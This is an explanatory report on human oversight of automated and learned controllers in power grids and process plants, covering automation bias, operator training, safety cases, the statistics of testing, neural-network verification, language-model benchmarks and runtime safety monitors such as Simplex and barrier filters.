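The largest body of evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA means degree of automation), by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, shares three authors with the meta-analysis and compares its result to felling trees, which fall harder the higher they are. For each experiment, the meta-analysis researchers ranked the conditions by amount of automation and by results, then calculated a correlation called Kendall's tau, which is +1 if more automation always went with a higher score and −1 if it always went with a lower one.

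| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The first three results are statistically significant, and the workload result falls just short of significance. Performance after a failure fell much more steeply, at −0.90, in experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. This is weak support for a rule that software may analyse but should not choose, because only two of the six experiments in that comparison seem to have measured performance after a failure, and Endsley and Kaber's result on awareness conflicts with the rule.

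Most of the 18 experiments used students, and only three used experts. None trained people beforehand by letting them experience an automation failure, so the results may exaggerate the problem for operators who have had that training.

Keeping even part of a decision may help people stay alert. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system perormance* (2014) describes a flight simulation with twelve professional pilots, in which software located and identified targets. The pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task when they kept control of weapon release than when the software did everything. Twelve people are too few to show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

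### Relying on software that is usually right

Complacency means checking automation too little because it has worked well so far. Automation bias means using its output instead of one's own judgement. People with this bias may miss a problem because the software did not flag it, or take a wrong action because the software recommended it.

In a 1993 study by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers without flying experience managed several simulated cockpit tasks at once while automation monitored the engines. They noticed about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students who had only gauges caught 97% of certain events, while students who also had an automated aid caught 59% of the same events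 when the aid failed to flag them.

But relying on good software is often the best policy, which makes the bias hard to train away. Suppose a forecast gives the right yes-or-no answer 99% of the time, an operator is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the forecast is right in 11 cases out of 12. An operator who always defers to it will do better on average than one who always overrides it, but will also defer in the one case out of 12 where the forecast is wrong.

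The operator therefore needs a way to recognise the twelfth case, such as information the software lacks. In the battery example, this might be a phone call from a factory that plans to run late.

### Does this happen in real control rooms?

Jamieson and Skraaning looked for the trade-off among expert operators in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). They used a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces a complete control room, and compared manual work with three levels of software automation as crews carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation coped no worse and scored higher on a measure of awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the trade-off has little to offer designers of complex systems.

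Wickens and colleagues object that the software kept working when the valve failed, and working software could well help people deal with a broken valve. They also argue that the awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not what the readings were. Each condition had eight crews, which may be too few to detect a difference. The crews' own ratings did show more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so laboratory data cannot be used to predict how people will perform in complex systems.

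The first objection is convincing, but it limits the conclusion rather than overturning it. Equipment often breaks while the automation still works, and the nuclear result suggests that automation does no harm then and may help. If a transformer fails while a forecasting controller's forecast is sound, the operator benefits from a calm control room. If the forecast is wrong, the situation is closer to the experiments in which people had to take over from failed software.

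The effect of automation also depends on workload. Bainbridge cites experiments by Ephrath and Young in which people controlled a single loop better by hand, but an autopilot gave better results in a complex cockpit simulator. In a study by Johannsen and Rouse, pilots on autopilot reported planning less deeply in abnormal environmental conditions, presumably because the autopilot was handling them, but more deeply in aircraft emergencies, when the autopilot left them free to think. Automation therefore seems to improve awareness when it takes over work that would distract people from a problem, and to reduce awareness when it takes over the problem itself. In a 2024 white paper, NERC likewise expects that AI could either improve or weaken grid operators' awareness.

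Relying on student samples is a bigger weakness for some questions than for others. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, sponsored three large experiments with novices on common control-room tasks, then tested formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator, and the results supported the earlier findings. But because students never had the skill, studying them cannot show how it fades over ten years.

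### Recent studies of operators

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested ways of supporting operators in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering. In two scenarios, pressure control or a nitrogen supply failed and there were few alarms. In a third, a cooling fault set off an alarm flood, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes.

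Prioritising the alarms made little difference in the two quieter scenarios but reduced errors in the flood (p = 0.034). That evidence is moderate at best, because the comparison involved 31 statistical tests, of which one or two would come out significant by chance. The prioritised group also had a longer "response time" in the flood, which is better, because the measure in that scenario was how long participants kept the temperature from spiking. Amazu and colleagues defined the measure this way but treat the longer time as a drawback. Moving procedures from paper to the screen had no significant effect on the outcome of the flood.

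Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction*, combined 212 event reports from Chinese nuclear plants with simulator trials and modelled how 11 factors affect operators' awareness. They found that training quality and stress mattered most. They also trained a neural network to predict operators' ratings of their own awareness, with an average error of 13.8%. Self-ratings are a weak target, though, because operators who have missed a fault do not know to lower their rating.

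*Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes training sessions for working grid operators from four utilities in a simulated control room at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. The trainer periodically asked operators what had changed, what state the grid was in and what would happen next. These questions did not capture all of their thinking, because operators quickly moved on to planning what to do. Managing alarms was a problem, especially for operators who rotated between workstations. Fallon suggests using the same terms everywhere and linking each alarm to a help file.

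AI advice has reached at least one grid control room. GridOptions, a tool from the Dutch grid company TenneT, suggests ways to relieve overloaded lines but leaves full control with the operator. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) uses it as an example and describes such tools as still at an early stage in control rooms. The framework recommends introducing AI support in small steps, so that operators can learn and develop appropriate trust, and exploring more advanced interaction later.

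ERCOT expects machine-learning advice to help its operators make faster, better-informed decisions in critical moments. Speed is easy to measure, but faster decisions are not an improvement if operators accept whatever appears first. A useful trial would include some wrong recommendations and count how many the operators accept. It would also test the same operators later without the tool, to see whether they had learned from it or come to depend on it.

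### Why telling people to pay attention does not work

Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Managers often tell staff to be more vigilant after an accident in which an operator missed something, but this does not remove that limit. Making operators write down readings does not solve the problem either, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

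Checking every decision would also take too long. Suppose software makes 200 recommendations in a 12-hour shift and one in 1,000 is wrong. At two minutes each, an operator would spend 6 hours and 40 minutes of every shift checking them, would find an average of one error every five shifts, and would have 5 hours and 20 minutes per shift for all other work. People become complacent mainly when several tasks compete for their attention, so extra checking can make them neglect something more important.

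Some software decisions involve more variables than a person can follow, so operators cannot check them in real time. Bainbridge argues that the operator can then judge only whether the result looks acceptable. If the company installed the software because human judgement was not good enough for the task, the operator has no sound basis for even that judgement. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that instructions do not prevent it.

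A system could instead try to detect when an operator has lost track of the situation. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) recruited 31 people at a university and used sensors to record their brain activity, eye movements, heart rate and other signals during a simplified flying task. The task paused 12 times for questions. The researchers then scored how well the signals predicted the answers, with 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average.

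The signals scored 0.36 for overall awareness, 0.14 for perception and 0.26 for projection, but 0.00 for understanding, so they would be a poor way to detect the loss of understanding that Endsley and Kiris found. Operators would also have to wear the sensors throughout every shift, although Smith and colleagues found that a smaller set could work about as well.

### Showing effort, reserve and intentions

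The simplest improvement for the power line is to show how hard the controller is working and how much reserve it has left. At 7 pm, a better display would show that the battery can last 67 minutes at the planned output and that the forecast requires 60. The charge level alone, 45%, looks comfortable. The thin margin was visible even at 5 pm, when the plan needed 190 of the 200 megawatt-hours. An alarm for any plan with less than 10% to spare would have restored the operator's hour of warning before the line reached its limit.

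*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) reports tests of this general approach in a full-scope nuclear simulator. The principle is that operators should be able to see the automation's responsibilities, goals and actions directly. The benefits claimed in the title are encouraging because the setting was realistic. But Bainbridge warns that people will not watch a display for a failure that almost never happens, so a low reserve also needs an alarm. If software generates the display, operators need another source for the main readings in case the software fails.

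Announcing actions in advance gives operators a chance to catch a wrong assumption. At 4:30 pm, the software could display a notice that the battery will discharge from 5 to 8 pm because demand is forecast to fall at 8. An operator who knows that the factory is running late could correct the forecast. This works only when operators have minutes to respond and few enough announcements to read. The notice also has to include the assumption, because an operator who sees only "battery will discharge at 5 pm" can't tell that the forecast is wrong.

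In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. The same year, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong advice if they had to make their own decision or wait before seeing it. Both experiments used online volunteers on everyday tasks, so they are weak evidence about control rooms. Still, asking operators for a quick estimate before showing them the software's plan takes little effort when there is time, and it gives them some practice.

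Fallon describes AI-literacy training that shows operators examples a model classified correctly and examples it classified incorrectly, so they learn where it tends to fail. This looks more useful than explaining each output, because it could help operators spot the rare disagreements in which the software is wrong.

### Keeping skills in use

Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. At Yokkaichi, manual control for one hour in every 12 would lose about a twelfth of the steam saving. Some operators would welcome the change. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the staff from switching to manual.

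Manual sessions have limits. A sensible manager schedules them when the process is calm, so operators practise ordinary adjustments, not emergencies. On a power grid, mistakes could affect customers, and nobody can clear a short circuit by hand in 60 milliseconds. Manual sessions are best suited to slow processes that people may have to take over.

Operators can train for emergencies in simulators. Bainbridge says a basic simulator is enough to teach how a process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Simulators can only reproduce faults that somebody has thought of, so training should also teach general ways to investigate unfamiliar problems. For anticipatory control, some drills should start with a wrong forecast and a nearly exhausted reserve, because drills in which the automation always works would teach operators to trust it.

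The laboratory's newer course gives grid operators 12 hours of training in critical thinking, with simulated events. Fallon plans to record which displays the operators open and compare the sequence with an ideal one. For example, the ideal sequence might be alarms, network diagram, generation, voltage, while an operator opens network diagram, alarms, generation, weather. Three displays match, one is extra and one is missing, so the content score is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%. Two of the three matching displays are in the right order, so the order score is 67%.

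Such scores could reveal that an operator never looks at voltage, but they could also penalise someone who has found a better way to investigate. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers too often treat variation in how people work as a problem to control, even though training, procedures and automation all depend on people being able to adapt. Trainers should therefore ask why an operator chose a different sequence before marking it wrong.

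Training also costs more per use as automation improves, because operators need the skills less often. Bainbridge argues that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. A company that justifies automation by cutting both staff and the training budget has probably overstated its savings.

### Planned handovers

Operators need time to regain their understanding of the process before they take over. For faults that develop within seconds, Bainbridge concludes that the response has to be automatic and reliable, and that the plant should not be built if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. For slower faults, the controller can hold the process steady while the operator works out what is happening.

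Much of the research on timed handovers concerns partly automated cars, where the driver mostly has to steer and brake. A driver might need a few seconds to take over, but that is a poor guide for grid operators, who have to understand a whole network. The 15 to 30 minutes that manual operators used to allow themselves is a more cautious starting point.

A handover message should say what the controller has been doing and why, what it planned to do next, how long its reserve will last, and who is in control of each task. In the battery example, if the controller had to call the operator when half an hour of reserve remained, it would call at about 7:37 pm. The operator could then start bringing in other generation while the battery still held the line at 950 megawatts.

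## What can testing show before a learned controller is allowed to act?

An operator with half an hour of battery reserve has time to take over from a controller. But software that restores a distribution feeder finishes in a minute or two, so a utility mostly has to decide in advance whether to trust it. Suppose a utility wants to replace its restoration software with a learned controller on 200 overhead feeders like the four-section one described earlier. After a fault, a neural network trained in a simulator would choose which switch to open or close next.

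### A safety case for the feeder controller

Before the controller sends any commands, the utility's engineers would write a safety case. In outline it might look like this:

| Part of the case | For the feeder controller |
|---|---|
| Claim | The controller sends power into a faulted section, or overloads a neighbouring feeder, in fewer than 1 in 10,000 restorations |
| Operating conditions | One fault at a time; readings less than a minute old; demand within the range used in training; no crew at work on the line |
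| Hazards | A live wire within reach of people; overheated wires; a wider outage; customers left without power needlessly |
| Evidence | Simulation, tests with real hardware, past faults, a period of giving advice only, a small release |
| Weakest step | The assumption that simulated faults resemble the ones these feeders will have |

A controller that never switched anything would satisfy this claim, so the case needs a second one about how much supply the controller restores.

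The operating conditions matter only if something can detect when they no longer hold. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz et al., 2026) points to ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard that emphasises defining these conditions, detecting when a system has left them and then falling back to safe behaviour. The feeder controller can check the age of a reading but cannot detect a crew, so it relies on a dispatcher remembering to mark the feeder as occupied.

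### Unsafe commands from working equipment

Engineers could start by using component failure rates to look for hazards. If switch B fails to open one time in 1,000, and its indicator wrongly shows "open" in one of every 100 such failures, the tie switch will close onto the fallen wire about once in 100,000 restorations. That rate is well within the claim, but it includes only closures caused by broken parts.

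System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from the commands instead. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. They draw each controller with the commands it sends and the feedback it receives, then ask how each command could be unsafe and why the controller might still give it. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) lists the possibilities: a controller may give a command in the wrong context, fail to give it, give it too early or too late, or keep it up for too long or too short a time. For the command "close the tie switch", the analysis might produce these examples:

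| How the command is unsafe | Example on the feeder |
|---|---|
| Missing | Training penalised overloads so heavily that the controller leaves sections 3 and 4 dark when it could restore them |
| Wrong context | A second tree fell on section 3 while it was dead, so no sensor saw a fault current there |
| Too early | Switch B reports "open" when its motor stops, slightly before the contacts have parted |
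| Too late | A slow radio link delivers the command 20 minutes later, when a crew has started work on section 3 |
| Too long | The tie switch stays closed into the evening peak, and the neighbouring feeder overloads |

Any of these cases can happen without a part failing, so multiplying failure rates would not find them. But each suggests a requirement, such as having commands expire after 30 seconds or having the controller recheck the neighbouring feeder's load every few minutes.

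Analysts cannot read a neural network's logic to find out why it might give an unsafe command. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) therefore divide the task into phases and test each one, adding sensor noise, delays and other disturbances until the controller does something unsafe. They use the results to restrict where the controller may operate or to retrain it. Their example is a delivery drone, but a feeder restoration also has phases: isolating the fault, restoring the other sections and returning to the normal layout. The researchers acknowledge that the method gives no formal guarantee and that people still have to interpret the results by hand.

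STPA produces no probabilities, and it takes a lot of expert work, as *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) points out. Its main value for testing is deciding what to test. If no test includes a second fallen tree, a million successful trials won't show whether the controller can handle one.

### Thirty thousand faults

Suppose the controller fails in a share p of restorations. The chance that it gets through n independent restorations without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

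p ≈ 3 ÷ n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, a clean run of that length would happen less than 5% of the time. The claim of 1 in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 restorations without a single failure. If one failure occurs, the 3 becomes 4.7 and the utility needs about 47,000.

If each feeder has two lasting faults a year, one feeder would take 15,000 years to produce 30,000 trials, and all 200 together would take 75 years. Retraining also changes the controller, so earlier trials are weaker evidence about the new version. A utility that retrained every year would have at most about 400 real trials of the current version, which could support a bound of only 1 in 133.

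The trials also have to be independent and representative. Fifty faults in one stormy night share the same weather and damaged radio links, so they count as fewer than fifty independent trials. Simulated trials can overlap too. *FLARE* (Subrahmanyam and Choudhary, 2026) tested language models on feeder restoration in 78,750 simulated runs, and no executed switching action broke a physical limit. But the main test set contains only 800 different faults, which the models saw repeatedly with better or worse sensor data. Subrahmanyam and Choudhary rightly group the versions of each fault when they calculate uncertainty. Eight hundred independent faults would support a bound of about 1 in 270, whereas treating every run as independent would give about 1 in 26,000.

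### From simulation to a limited release

No single kind of test can provide all the evidence, so engineers usually run several, starting with those where a mistake would do the least harm.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Bad choices in many thousands of faults, including ones too dangerous to stage | Anything the simulator leaves out |
| Hardware in the loop | Timing errors and misread signals in real devices | The condition of equipment in the field |
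| Replay of past faults | Trouble with real, incomplete sensor data | What would have followed a different choice |
| Shadow operation | Trouble with live data from today's network | The effects of the controller's own actions |
| Limited release | The effects of those actions on real equipment | Rare failures |

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the real controller and relays to a computer that simulates the feeder in real time. If they include a real switch, they could discover that it reports "open" too soon, but not that the switch on a particular pole has rusted.

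Replay tests the controller on records of real faults. Ten years of records from 200 feeders would cover about 4,000 faults, far more than any trial could collect quickly. But the records show only what happened after the switching that somebody did at the time. If the controller would have closed a different switch, engineers have to simulate what would have happened next. Older records may also date from when the feeders had much less rooftop solar.

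In shadow operation, the controller receives live data and records what it would do, while the existing system or an operator does the switching. The Yokkaichi column's six months of recommendations were a version of this, with a decision about every 15 minutes. But six months on the 200 feeders would produce only about 200 faults. Even if the controller handled every fault correctly, the upper bound on its error rate would be 1.5%, or 150 times the claimed rate. When the controller and an operator disagree, somebody has to work out which was right. Even when they agree, both may be wrong because they relied on the same incorrect network diagram.

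A limited release might cover 20 feeders whose neighbors have plenty of spare capacity. They would have about 40 faults in a year, enough to find common problems. Choosing these feeders protects customers, but it also makes the results less representative of the other 180.

### When the simulator is wrong

Only simulation can produce 30,000 trials in a reasonable time, so the safety case depends on the simulator's accuracy. Suppose the controller fails in 1 of 10,000 simulated restorations, but the simulator misrepresents 1 in 200 real ones in a way that matters. If the controller fails in half of those, its real failure rate is about 0.26%, or 26 times the simulated rate. Running more simulations would make the estimate of the simulated rate more precise but would not reveal this difference. If the utility relied only on comparing simulations with real faults, it would again need about 30,000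 real faults to show that such errors affect fewer than 1 in 10,000.

*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) tests AI agents on 41 kinds of engineering task. In one test case, three agents had to find the faulted section of a network. All three named the same section, which matched the fault sensors and the customer complaints, but the scoring program marked them wrong. The program had an off-by-one error in its model of which sensors the fault current passes. Its self-check missed the error because the reference solution used the same function. A utility that used this program to train and test a controller could have taught the controller the error and then given it a perfect score.

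*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shared mistake in factory control. An AI workflow wrote both a program to pass a workpiece to a receiver and the properties for checking that program. Both required confirmation of receipt before the release, but the receiver could confirm only after the release. The program passed its checks even though it could never finish the job.

The clean record in FLARE has a related weakness. A fixed check, or guard, tested each proposed tie closure on a copy of the simulated network and rejected any that would break a limit. Because the guard and the test used the same network, the guard could not be misled by an outdated diagram or a broken switch indicator, as a guard on a real feeder could be. The simulator also assumes that the three phases of the line are balanced and does not model short-circuit behaviour, so it cannot show whether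 a neighbouring relay would detect a wire on dry ground. Subrahmanyam and Choudhary conclude that the results do not support autonomous operation.

### Proofs that cover a whole range of inputs

Formal verification tries to prove that a network's output stays within limits for every input in a range, including inputs that nobody tested. Suppose a tiny network decides how many megawatts to move to a neighbouring feeder that has x megawatts to spare:

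y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

Engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between 0 and 2. Over the whole range, the first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1. If a verifier bounds the terms separately, all it can conclude is that y is at most 2, which settles nothing. It can then split the range and try again:

| Range of x | Highest first term | Lowest second term | Upper bound on y |
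|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

This proves the limit for every value of x, although the true maximum is only 1. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this with sloping lines instead of fixed bounds and can process tens of thousands of sub-ranges at once. It returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". An "unknown" may mean only that the tool ran out of time, since the computation can grow exponentially with network size.

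Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, applied the tool to networks that choose generator settings for simulated grids of 57 to 793 buses (connection points). Each network had three hidden layers of 75 to 250 neurons, making it far smaller than a language model. The guarantees covered every combination of loads between 60% and 100% of normal. As expected, the guaranteed worst-case violations were larger than the worst found in 5,000 test samples.

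In the networks that set generator output and voltage directly, penalising the worst case during training cut the worst violation of generator output limits by at least 55%. It cut the worst violation of generator voltage limits to zero on the 118-bus grid and to at most 0.1 per unit (10% of nominal voltage) on the others. Giraud and colleagues describe this as verifying all operational constraints, but in most cases they proved how large a violation could be, not that none could occur. A voltage that far outside its limits would be a serious problem on a real grid.

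These networks also make one decision at a time, whereas the feeder controller makes a sequence. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) warn in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a controller can pass a check at every step and still reach an unsafe state through accumulated errors. Proving that a whole sequence is safe requires a model of the feeder as well as the network, and the bounds get looser with each step. For larger systems, researchers sometimes use testing instead. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025), for example, uses formal proofs for small power systems and tests for medium-sized ones.

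A proof can also depend on measurements. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) certifies a learned heating and cooling controller for eight zones of a simulated building. The certificate assumes a limit on how quickly temperatures can respond, which the researchers estimated from recorded data. If temperatures in a real building responded faster than that limit in a situation the data didn't cover, the certificate might not hold.

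On the feeder, engineers could probably prove that the network never closes the tie switch while switch B reads "closed". That proof would be useful, but it covers only the reading, so a false "open" reading could still lead the controller to close the tie switch onto the fallen wire.

### How language-model agents perform

Many recent tests of AI on infrastructure tasks use language models. FLARE measures a restoration by its normalised regret:

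R = (C − C*) ÷ (C₀ − C*)

C is the energy that customers go without over four hours, weighted more heavily for commercial and industrial customers. C* is the same figure for the best plan the researchers found, and C₀ is the figure if nobody does anything. A score of 0 is as good as the best plan, and a score of 1 is no better than doing nothing.

All five models in FLARE had a median regret of zero, so each matched the best plan at least half the time. But in the worst 5% of runs, even the best model had a regret of 0.81 or higher. The models proposed 16 to 21 unsafe actions per 100 restorations. The guard rejected 15,706 proposals in all, 96.4% of which would have broken a physical limit. With noisy sensor data, an idealised version of conventional restoration logic had an average regret of 0.054, compared with 0.089 for the best language model.

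These models were versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral Small 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, all small and old by late 2026, so the results are weak evidence of what the strongest models could do. Other designs also check a model's output before it reaches the switches. *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (Li, 2026) lets language-model agents choose only from feasible actions and runs a power-flow calculation before carrying out a plan. For process plants, *From Detection to Action* (2026) similarly checks plans against interlocks and operating limits, and reports that existing language-model tools do not yet provide deployable fault handling.

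Stronger models do very well on small, self-contained problems. In Trashchenkov's June 2026 tests, GPT-5.5 gave an acceptable answer to all 41 newly generated cases. Cheaper models averaged between 0.44 and 0.93 out of 1, depending on the model and the software around it, and one answer gave a fault current a thousand times too low. Even if the 41 cases were representative restorations, a perfect score would only show that the failure rate is probably below about 7%.

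Open-ended searches are harder. In *PowerAgentBench-SS*, Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find the 20 most damaging pairs of line outages among 1,035 on a simulated grid, using at most 80 checks. GPT-5.5 found 30% of them on average, while a simple rule, which checked the most heavily loaded lines first, found 52%. None of the language models tried to fix the problems they found, although they had a tool for it.

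*PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on questions about records from 761 simulated devices. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with an average of 74.2% of answers completely correct, but it scored only 48.7% on questions that compared several devices, where most of the other models scored near zero. Each model had five minutes and 50 tool calls per question, so some might have done better with more time.

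Kim and colleagues give the clearest comparison of older and newer models. Each model wrote control programs for simulated factory equipment in a single attempt, without tools or feedback. In the hard tasks, separate jobs shared equipment. The table combines the results for moving machinery and handling materials.

| Model | Success on easy cases | Success on hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9% | 0% |
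| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 75% | 1% |

OpenAI's newer model is far better than its older one. The Gemini results are mixed, possibly because Flash models are built for speed. On hard machinery tasks, GPT-5.5's programs broke a safety rule in 65% of the cases that ran. Automatic checking and rewriting did not consistently improve results.

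None of these tests includes the strongest models available in December 2026, which would probably score higher. But even a perfect score on a few hundred tasks would fall far short of showing a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

### Can a safety case become paperwork?

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case, which had not dealt properly with the fire hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so the task became a paperwork exercise. Leveson has argued more generally that engineers who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and may overlook evidence that it isn't.

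Defenders reply that these are failings of badly written cases. Tim Kelly, who developed a widely used notation for safety cases at the University of York, had warned about documents that nobody uses and arguments written afterwards to justify a design. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter cases written by the people responsible for the equipment, rather than abandoning safety cases. Defenders also say that an explicit argument lets a reviewer see which step is weak, while a completed checklist may not.

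On learned controllers, the defenders have the better argument, because the functional-safety standards do not yet offer a settled checklist to use instead. But the critics are right about what would go wrong on the feeders. If the utility treated the case as paperwork, it would cite a million successful simulations without reporting how often the simulator is wrong. In an honest case, it would admit that testing cannot support the claim of 1 in 10,000. It could then make a weaker claim, keep requiring an operator to approve each restoration, or put a simple fixed check between the controller and the switches and concentrate its evidence on that check.

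It would also help to pay someone outside the project to look for ways the controller could cause harm, and to decide before the trial what results would end it. One live wire in a faulted section should be enough to stop the release on all 20 feeders. After retraining, the controller should not be allowed to act until engineers have repeated the tests.

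## What limits and fallbacks can hold a controller safe while it runs?

The utility with 200 feeders could never collect the 30,000 clean restorations it needed to trust a learned controller on its own. It would need far fewer if a simple fixed check screened the controller's actions before they reached the switches. If the controller proposes an unsafe action in at most 1 of 200 restorations, and the check lets through at most 1% of unsafe proposals, an unsafe action reaches the switches in at most 1 of 20,000 restorations. About 600 restorations without an unsafe proposal would support the first rate, and 18 months of shadow operation could supply them. To support the second, the check would have to block about 300 unsafe proposals without missing any, and engineers can generate those proposals in a simulator. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the check does not share the controller's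 mistakes.

Training alone cannot guarantee that a controller stays safe while it runs. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) notes that penalising violations during training gives no hard guarantee at any particular step. Process plants need limits that hold in every run, according to *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), whereas standard constrained training limits violations only on average. A controller could meet the average limit and still badly overpressurise one batch in 1,000.

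### A capable controller with a simple one behind it

Engineers call the usual arrangement Simplex. A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the equipment. A monitor checks the controller's next action and can hand control to a simpler backup. Engineers verify the monitor and the backup but treat the high-performance controller as untrusted. They first used Simplex to try out new controllers and update running ones safely, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), and it has since spread to flight control and spacecraft.

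Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, tested it on a simulated microgrid, a small grid that can run by itself. A neural network controlled the voltage of a solar inverter, which had to stay within 3% of 480 volts. The backup was a conventional droop controller, which adjusts output in proportion to the deviation. One control cycle took 3.2 milliseconds:

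1. The neural network reads the inverter's currents and proposes a setting.
2. The monitor predicts the microgrid's state at the next step and allows for the largest error the prediction could contain.
3. It checks that the backup could still keep the voltage within limits from that state.
4. If so, the inverter uses the proposed setting. If not, the backup takes over at once.
5. The neural network gets control back only when the margin is large enough to last several steps, so that the two controllers do not keep swapping.

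The neural network was worth having because in one layout it brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 milliseconds for the backup. An attack program found 19 manipulated inputs that made the network break the voltage limit when it ran alone, but none of them caused a violation when it ran with Simplex.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

The monitor has to switch to the backup before the system reaches a limit, because the backup takes time to work. Suppose a learned controller sets the steam on the distillation column described earlier. The pressure must stay below the 8-bar alarm and is rising by 0.3 bar a minute. When the backup cuts the steam, heat already in the column keeps the pressure rising at the same rate for two minutes, adding 0.6 bar. The rise then fades out over two more minutes, adding another 0.3 bar. The pressure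 therefore climbs 0.9 bar after the switch. If the monitor checks once a minute, the pressure can also climb 0.3 bar between checks, so the monitor has to switch at 6.8 bar. If it waited until 7.9 bar, the pressure would peak at 8.8.

A threshold on pressure alone is not enough, because whether the backup can take over safely also depends on how fast the pressure is rising. The backup can take over safely at a steady 7.5 bar, but if the pressure is 7.5 bar and rising by 0.3 bar a minute, it is already too late. Engineers call a state recoverable if the backup can take over from it and keep the system within its limits from then on.

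The learned controller can use only the states that engineers have proved recoverable. If they can prove recovery only up to 6.5 bar, the plant loses the range from 6.5 to 6.8 bar, even though the backup could have recovered the plant from there. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) widen the usable range for mobile robots by choosing among several backups according to the situation.

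A check that looks only one step ahead can approve a series of actions that leads to a state with no safe action left. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, simulated each proposed switching action and blocked any that would overload a line. On a small test grid, this raised a learned controller's average survival from 164 to 188 steps out of 200. Random actions with the same kind of check lasted only 102 steps. The runs that ended early do not fit Malik's description of safety as an invariant of the system. In those runs, the grid probably reached states in which every available action was bad.

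Predictive safety filters address this by planning further ahead. They accept an action only if a complete backup plan exists for the steps after it, and they keep that plan ready. *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026) applies the method to a construction vehicle. The backup plan is only as safe as the prediction model is accurate, so the filter adds a conservative margin for the model's errors.

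### The barrier condition

Simplex replaces the whole controller when something looks wrong. A barrier filter instead makes the smallest correction that keeps the system from approaching a limit too fast. In discrete steps, the condition is:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − g) × h(current state)

Here h is the distance to the limit, and g, between 0 and 1, is the largest share of that distance the controller may use up in one step.

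If the voltage limit is 1.05 times normal and the present value is 1.03, the distance h is 0.02. With g at 0.5, at least 0.01 must remain after the next step, so the voltage may rise to at most 1.04 in that step and 1.045 in the one after.

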